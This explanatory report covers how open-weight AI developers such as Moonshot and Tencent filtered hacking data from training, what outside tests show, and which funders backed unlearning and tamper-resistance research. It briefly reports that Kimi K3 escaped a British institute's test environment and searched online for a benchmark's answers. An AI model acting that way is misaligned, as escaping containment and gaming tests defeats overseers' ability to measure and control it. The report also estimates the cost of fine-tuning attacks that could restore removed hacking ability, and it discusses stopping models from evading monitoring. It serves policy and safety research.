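The institutes called their results preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, they could run only some of their usual tests, and they estimated the model's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that K3 was the first open-weight model the company had evaluated with a verified solve on CyScenarioBench. This is one of Irregular's harder tests and requires a model to keep track of an attack over many stages.

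In August, K3 escaped from a test environment run by the British institute and looked online for a benchmark's answers. It did not try to break into other companies' websites. Two months later, Moonshot announced a successor trained without some of the hacking material.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of K3 with far more post-training, much of it *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. As this training increased, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

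According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter article on the launch (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its mid-training data and to a set of security tasks used in reinforcement learning. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and post-training. For the version it planned to publish, Moonshot removed the security data from both mid-training and reinforcement learning and kept the general coding tasks.

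It measured the effect with an internal test called xdev-bench-hard, based on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution against a target with its usual defences on. The released model scored 81.0% on this test, and the version trained without the removal scored 90.5%.

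K3 had scored only 33.3% on the same test, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removal therefore prevented

(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 17%

of the improvement that the new training would otherwise have produced. The other 83% remained, although Moonshot had removed the two sources it identified. Some security material may have slipped through, but general practice at coding probably accounts for much of the rest.

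Allowing three attempts per task may hide part of the effect of filtering. If every task were equally hard, a model that solved 90.5% of them within three attempts would succeed about 54% of the time on each attempt, and one that solved 81.0% would succeed about 42% of the time. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that the filtered model may be noticeably less reliable. That would matter in an attack where a failed attempt alerts the victim.

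Moonshot's method also differs from that of *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered the material out from the start of pretraining. K3.1 Pro began as K3, and the removal Maier describes took place in later stages, so anything K3 had learned about hacking during pretraining was presumably still in the weights. That would make the removed ability easier to restore, because an attacker could draw out existing knowledge as well as teach the model new material.

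Moonshot's figures are for the model as released, not after an attacker has fine-tuned it, and Maier mentions no test of fine-tuning. The licence explicitly permits users to fine-tune the model, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

The model's size is some protection. The full file takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or about 1.4 in a compressed form, and ordinary home computers can't run it, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 noted. But K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. By the rule for training computation used earlier, repeating the 300-million-token attack from *Deep Ignorance* would take

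6 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × (3.0 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations,

about 15 times as many as the original attack. At the same price and efficiency that would cost about $1,500. The real cost would be higher, since the attacker would have to rent many machines at once to hold the model and would run them less efficiently. Nobody has shown that an attack of this length would restore the lost hacking ability, but the calculations alone probably wouldn't deter a well-funded criminal group.

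### What outsiders could check

When Moonshot announced the model, nobody had independently verified its cyber figures. Within two days, however, the testing company Artificial Analysis had published scores of its own, which Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, compared with those for K3. All the available comparisons show a large increase:

| Test | Who ran it | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
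|---|---|---|---|
| xdev-bench-hard | Moonshot | 33.3% | 81.0% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | Artificial Analysis | 58% | 95% |
| Cyber Index | Artificial Analysis | 41% | 64% |
| ExploitBench | The two institutes (K3); Moonshot's published table (K3.1 Pro) | 32% | 74.7% |

The two ExploitBench scores may come from different set-ups, so the size of that increase is uncertain.

These results confirm that the filtered model is good at hacking, but not that the filter reduced that ability, because only Moonshot has the unfiltered version. An outside group would need access to both versions to verify the 9.5-point difference, and Moonshot could provide it without publishing the unfiltered one.

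Moonshot explained the removal by saying it didn't want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed-weight models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders check old software that few people review, and that cyber abilities should spread gradually instead of staying with a few companies.

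This reasoning is closer to the marginal-risk view than to the argument that refusals fail. Moonshot compared its model with what was already available and removed enough to stay behind the leaders. Its claim about three months is plausible. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, close to the 76.2% that the top American models averaged in July. The newer American models score between 83% and 100% in Moonshot's published table.

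But a closed-weight model is a doubtful baseline for an open release, as o3 was for gpt-oss. A stricter comparison would be with other open-weight models, where the evidence conflicts. On Moonshot's own test, the filtered K3.1 Pro scored just below the 85.7% of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which the unfiltered version would have beaten. On Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, the filtered model beat a recent version of V4.1-Flash by 64% to 57%, and Colville reports that it scored higher than any other open-weight model on the company's cyber benchmarks. If the outside test is the better guide, Moonshot released a model with stronger cyber capabilities than any that people could already download.

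According to Colville, K3.1 Pro also didn't refuse any of Artificial Analysis's cyber questions on safety grounds, unlike other Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen. In cybersecurity, Moonshot seems to have relied mainly on removing hazardous knowledge rather than on refusals, but the removal left most of the model's cyber ability in place.

The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 4 November, as promised. Huawei announced the same day that its AI chips could run the model, according to IT之家's *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署* (2026).

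Colville concludes from the case that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but doesn't stop it while general coding keeps improving. The figures fit this conclusion, though they come from one pair of models on one company's test. The case provides little evidence about biology, where filtering has a better chance of working, because the measures that Maier and Reuters describe covered only hacking. On BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, K3.1 Pro scored 80.6%, almost level with the 81.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This suggests that Moonshot left the model's knowledge of biology largely intact, though it doesn't show that the model could help anyone make a weapon.

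### Tencent and Alibaba

Tencent released its model Hy4 on the day K3.1 Pro's weights came out. It limited Hy4's cybersecurity training to defensive uses, such as identifying software flaws and helping to fix them. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* lists exploit development, reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions) and penetration testing among the subjects Tencent filtered out. Tencent cited the potential risk from advanced cyber and biological capabilities.

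Defenders and attackers use some of the same skills, which limits this approach too. Hy4 may still be able to find flaws, which attackers also want, and it may be less useful to penetration testers, who are usually defenders. Tencent has not published a comparison with an unfiltered version that would show how much either group lost.

Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent's internal security specialists tested Hy4 and found no sign that it posed a higher risk of helping users break into software. The company also said the model could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. It gave no outside confirmation at launch. In its press release, Tencent said it planned to publish the weights and safety documents within days. Outsiders can examine a safety report before the weights are public only if the developer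 publishes the report first.

Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world, went further in one respect by launching the latest version of its flagship without publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson say Alibaba's recent models also had weaker offensive abilities and stronger defensive ones. They don't quote an explanation from the company for keeping the weights private.

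By withholding the weights, Alibaba keeps control of its flagship model, and customers who want the best version have to use it on Alibaba's terms. Safety concerns and ordinary business strategy could both explain the decision, and without a stated reason there's no good way to tell which mattered more.

Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. This approach can reduce the harm from an open model without making it less capable, as long as the organisations fix the flaws in time.

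### Why they might have done it

China's Ministry of Commerce proposed new export controls about a week before K3.1 Pro's release and a few weeks before Hy4's. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious software and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The ministry said such tools could threaten critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. Large language models that officials considered "world-leading" could also face limits on use abroad.

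The draft gave Chinese developers a reason to make their models look less dangerous. If publishing weights online counted as an export, a company whose model was good at hacking might lose the right to publish it. Charles Li, chief analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly regards hacking abilities as strategic assets.

The timing makes it unlikely that the published draft caused Moonshot's decision. Moonshot had to remove the data, train the model on what remained, train a comparison version and test both, which it could hardly have done in a week with a model of this size. Tencent had a little longer, but it too would probably have chosen its training data before the ministry published the draft. Both companies might have known about the proposal in advance or responded to earlier signals from the government, but the reasons they gave publicly concern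 misuse and the frontier of cyber capability, not the draft.

Removal would also be a poor way to comply. A model that solves 81% of exploit tasks could still count as a tool for finding flaws, whatever its developer left out of the training data. The draft explains Alibaba's choice somewhat better, since a model whose weights stay in China is easier to keep within export rules, but that is only a guess about Alibaba's motives.

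It is hard to judge how much commercial motives influenced Moonshot's filtering. The company sells K3.1 Pro mainly on its ability to write software and carry out long office tasks, and it kept the general coding data that supports both. Filtering out more hacking ability might have damaged the product. Moonshot also had a political reason to limit that ability. In July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and an open model that enabled a serious cyberattack would have strengthened the case for sanctions.

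Moonshot also profits from controlling access to its models. It offered K3.1 Pro through its own service for 12 days before releasing the weights. Its licence requires companies that sell access to the model and have annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement. These terms suggest that Moonshot wants income from an open model, but they don't explain the filter, since it could have imposed the same terms on an unfiltered model.

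One could also dismiss the filtering as marketing, because Moonshot announced it at a product launch, measured it with a private test and won headlines about reduced hacking skills, although the model was much better at hacking than its predecessor. Maier, who welcomes the comparison, says the effect is more modest than the framing suggests. Franzen reported that K3.1 Pro was also the subject of an alleged paid-influencer scandal on X, although that has no bearing on whether the filter works. Tencent also had a reputation to protect, having disclosed in October that AI agents it used for testing had browsed the web in unintended ways.

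The marketing explanation fits Moonshot less well than it might seem. A company that cared only about appearances could have announced that it had removed hacking data without publishing any figures. Moonshot published figures for both versions, which critics then used to argue that the removal had achieved little. EleutherAI had complained a year earlier that developers who mentioned filtering rarely explained how much effect it had, and Moonshot did better than most. Tencent's similar claim is easier to suspect of being marketing because it came without a comparison.

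The companies probably had mixed motives, but a filter's effect doesn't depend on why a company built it. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing offensive material was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, though not a perfect one. That judgement is fair, since filtering is inexpensive and does some good, but by Moonshot's figures the benefit in cybersecurity is small. No developer covered here has published a test of whether the benefit survives fine-tuning by an outsider.

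### The developers' choices compared

| Developer and model | Date | Material removed | Stated reason | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 2 | July 2023 | Some sites with much personal data | Privacy; wanted a widely usable model, so filtered little else | No removal of weapons knowledge to verify |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 2024 | Sites with unsafe, adult or personal content | General safety and privacy | No unfiltered version for outsiders to compare |
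| Google, Gemma 3 | March 2025 | Child abuse material; some personal and sensitive data | General safety and privacy | No unfiltered version for outsiders to compare |
| DeepSeek, R1 | January 2025 | No removal of weapons knowledge announced | None given | No removal to verify |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | No removal of hacking data announced | None given | British and American institutes tested its hacking ability |
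| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026; weights in November | Security data from mid-training and reinforcement learning | Not to extend the frontier of cyber capability | Artificial Analysis tested its ability, but not the effect of removal |
| Tencent, Hy4 | November 2026; weights to follow | Exploit development, reverse engineering, penetration testing | Risks from cyber and biological capabilities | Internal tests only at launch |
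| Alibaba, latest Qwen flagship | By November 2026 | Offensive abilities reduced, method not specified; weights withheld | None reported | None reported |

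## What funders and research institutes took up

Funders have paid for research on removing knowledge from models, but few have given open weights as the reason. Little money can be tied to the open-weight argument. The argument has had more influence on what researchers work on, especially at the UK AI Security Institute.

A grant for unlearning doesn't by itself show that the funder accepts the open-weight argument. Researchers studied unlearning before anyone applied it to weapons, partly because European data protection law lets people ask companies to erase personal data that a model may already have learned from. A funder might also worry about misuse of hosted models. The wording of a grant or call for proposals is the best guide to the funder's reasons, though it may omit some.

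### Open Philanthropy's call for unlearning research

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, said in its *Request for Proposals* (2025) that it expected to spend about $40 million over five months on technical AI safety research. It listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites. "Robust unlearning" was on the list but was not a favourite, although the other four areas in its group were. Open Philanthropy was mainly concerned that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them.

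Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the 21 research areas, mentions three uses for unlearning. A developer could remove virology so that a model wouldn't help more people build biological weapons. It could remove information about how companies monitor AI agents, which would make the monitoring harder for the model to evade. Unlearning could also limit the damage if somebody stole a model. The section on unlearning doesn't mention open-weight models, which the guide mentions elsewhere as something to run experiments on.

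Open Philanthropy's required test would nevertheless suit an open-weight model. Applicants had to assume an attacker who has the weights but not the removed information. Suppose a developer tries to remove 1,000 unrelated facts. The testers fine-tune the model on 800 of them and then ask about the other 200. If the model gets those right, the facts must still have been in the weights, because the testers never supplied them. Someone who steals the weights can do the same things to a model as someone who downloads them legally, so a method that passed would be useful in both cases. But passing would not show how well the model resists an attacker who has texts on the subject, as the attackers in *Deep Ignorance* did.

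Open Philanthropy wrote that existing methods "utterly fail" to remove the information. It suggested running this test on methods that nobody had yet tested this way, including TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks. It also suggested trying to unlearn facts that a model had inferred but that no training document stated, which bears on the objection that a model could work out what a filter removed.

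The call led to at least two unlearning grants. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Mellon University* (2025) records a two-year grant of $584,108, awarded in May 2025, for work led by Virginia Smith and Steven Wu. Good Ventures' *Michigan State University* records a two-year grant of $484,000 for Sijia Liu, Shiyu Chang, Mingyi Hong and three graduate students. OptimAI Lab (2025) announced the second grant in May 2025 and described the project as theory and algorithms for unlearning in language models. None of these descriptions mentions open weights.

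The two grants add up to $1,068,108, or about 2.7% of the $40 million that Open Philanthropy expected to spend. Open Philanthropy may have funded other work on unlearning, so the total and the share could be higher. The grants funded removal, but the stated reasons were concerns about weapons, evasion of monitoring and theft.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has endorsed the open-weight argument much more directly. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names training data curation, which includes filtering, as one of the two most important techniques for managing these risks. The other is the full-access audit, in which testers get the weights and can fine-tune the model to find out how dangerous somebody could make it. The researchers say that future work could change this judgement, and they also call tamper-resistant fine-tuning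 a major area for progress.

The institute contributed staff to *Deep Ignorance*, which EleutherAI describes as a collaboration with the institute and the University of Oxford. Stephen Casper, Robert Kirk and Geoffrey Irving, who have all worked at the institute, co-wrote the study. In the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, the senior author, Yarin Gal, said that "a remaining massive challenge is safeguarding open weight models". This is the best evidence that the argument influenced public research, because the institute and its partners all cited open weights as their motive. Neither EleutherAI nor Oxford gave a monetary value for the institute's contribution.

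The institute's grant programmes have broader aims. Its Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with £5 million, according to the UK government. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists awards of £50,000 to £200,000 per project, and Business Wales lists the fund's four areas as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Work on tamper resistance could fit under safeguards. But the institute describes the fund in terms of attackers who try to bypass safeguards, which is also a problem for closed-weight models. The description doesn't mention open weights, though the institute refers applicants to a separate list of research priorities.

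An earlier programme, the Systemic Safety Grants, selected 20 projects to make society more resilient to AI-related risks. That aim is closer to the view that the main defences should be outside the model.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project invites projects on "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems" (*How to apply*, 2025), which would exist even if every developer kept its weights private. The first round gave £27 million to 60 projects, with some of the money coming from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic (Cummings, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, 2026). That is more than five times the Challenge Fund's budget.

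### Industry money and the Center for AI Safety

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that leading AI developers set up to work on safety. In late 2023, developers and philanthropic partners created its AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund is meant to support responsible development of frontier models, reduce their risks and enable independent, standardised evaluations. One grant went to the University of Illinois to evaluate the cybersecurity risks of AI agents, and another to the University of Toronto to study how sanctions regulate groups of AI agents. The fund's aims are broad enough that it could pay for work on tampering, but neither open weights nor the removal of hazardous knowledge is a stated purpose.

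The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had a more direct part in the research. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote both the WMDP paper and the TAR paper by Tamirisa and colleagues. The TAR paper clearly reflects the open-weight argument, as its title, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, shows. WMDP is weaker evidence of the argument's influence, because it was written mainly with closed-weight models in mind.

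In the United States, the NTIA's 2024 report on open-weight models gave policy advice but did not provide any money for research.

### A research agenda for open weights

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which Casper and colleagues published in a machine-learning journal in March 2026, is the fullest statement of what advocates want researchers to do. Its 22 authors agreed on what to study, although some of them disagree about how much removal can achieve. They include Peter Henderson, who proposed task blocking, Rishi Bommasani, who helped develop the marginal-risk framework, and Ilia Shumailov, who argued that no removal method could stop a model from using supplied documents. Four of the authors are from the UK AI Security Institute and two are from the Center for AI Safety.

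The paper sets out 16 problems in five groups, which follow a model from training to use:

| Group | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3 | Which kinds of harm can filtering prevent? |
| Tamper-resistant training and unlearning | 3 | How can a safeguard survive hostile fine-tuning? |
| Tests under tampering | 4 | Which attacks should testers try? |
| Staged release | 3 | Can a developer keep part of a model on its own servers? |
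| Tracing models after release | 3 | Can a hidden mark in the weights survive fine-tuning? |

The first problem on training data is why filtering works for some harms and not others. Casper and colleagues note that filtering reduced knowledge of biological risks in some studies but had little effect in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers publish too little about their filters for researchers to tell easily whether the difference comes from the subject or the filter.

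The second is how to filter at a much larger scale. A filter has to work on many languages and on images as well as text. It may also have to catch a larger share of the hazardous material when a model learns more from each document. The third is whether a model can acquire a dangerous ability from harmless texts, and how much text that would take. Casper and colleagues want researchers to study this in frontier models as well as in simple experiments.

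For unlearning, they first note that papers introducing a new defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last for only several hundred steps. Part of this gap could come from the units, because one step usually uses several examples. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps would use 9,600. But independent attackers also choose settings that a defence's inventors didn't prepare for, so the attackers' results are a better guide to what would happen after a release.

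Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to improve tamper resistance. Developers could apply a method for much longer, or during pretraining, roughly as Glarou and Jaggi did with suppression. They could also train against a wider range of attacks, or study models that never learned a subject and try to make an unlearned model resemble them internally. Casper and colleagues accept that methods applied after pretraining may have a fundamental limit.

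The other two unlearning problems are how to give a model false beliefs about a dangerous procedure without damaging its other knowledge, and how to stop it from using hazardous documents it finds or receives. *Deep Ignorance* found no durable solution to either.

Solving one of the later problems could help outsiders check claims such as Moonshot's. A developer could use a cryptographic "proof of training" to show that it had excluded certain data without revealing the rest. The proof would confirm that the developer had used a filter, but not how much effect the filter had. The method also still takes far too much computation to use on a model trained on trillions of pieces of text.

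Developers had taken up little of this agenda by late 2025. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight models released that year, one from each organisation. Six developers mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI reported testing its model under hostile fine-tuning before release. Casper and colleagues point out that the developers may have done more than they documented.

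They also say that private companies have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open models. The work takes a lot of investment, and even a successful safeguard resists only a certain amount of tampering. This would be a good reason for public and charitable funders to pay for the work, but the grants described above mostly went to other problems.

### The cost of testing a filter

To test whether filtering works, researchers have to pretrain at least two models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with everything else the same. By contrast, they can test an unlearning method on a model that someone else has already trained.

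The computation needed depends on the number of parameters and tokens, so the cost of filtering research varies enormously with the size of the model. These estimates use the rule for training computation given earlier, and assume the same efficiency as *Deep Ignorance* and a price of $3 per chip-hour:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Rough cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi's largest model | 1.03 billion | About 20 billion | $300 |
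| Largest model in the protein study | 3 billion | 315 billion | $12,000 |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | $47,000 |
| A model like Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | About 15 trillion | $1.5 million |

A university group can afford to study filtering in small models. But small models contain too little hazardous knowledge for researchers to measure what a filter removed, and the results may not hold for larger models. Repeating *Deep Ignorance* on a model like Llama 3.1 8B, which has more hazardous knowledge to remove, would cost about $3 million for one pair of models, filtered and unfiltered. Repeating it on a frontier model would cost far more.

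A careful study needs more than one pair. Comparing four filters with an unfiltered baseline, and training each version three times to measure chance variation, would take 15 runs. At the scale of *Deep Ignorance*, that would cost about $700,000, which is more than the Carnegie Mellon grant. The largest award from the Challenge Fund would pay for about five runs if the researchers spent nothing on salaries. Mistakes are expensive too, because researchers may not discover that a filter has failed until they have finished training the model.

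EleutherAI relied partly on donations and shared equipment. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the chips EleutherAI used to develop the filters, and the tampering experiments ran on Isambard, a British computing cluster. The Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship programme supported Kyle O'Brien for part of the work. EleutherAI hopes that cheaper chips and better software will encourage more researchers outside companies to study pretraining.

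EleutherAI also released the models so that other groups could attack them without paying for pretraining, and Rosati and colleagues did so. Public models make it much cheaper to check an existing filter, but testing an idea for a better one still requires pretraining a model.
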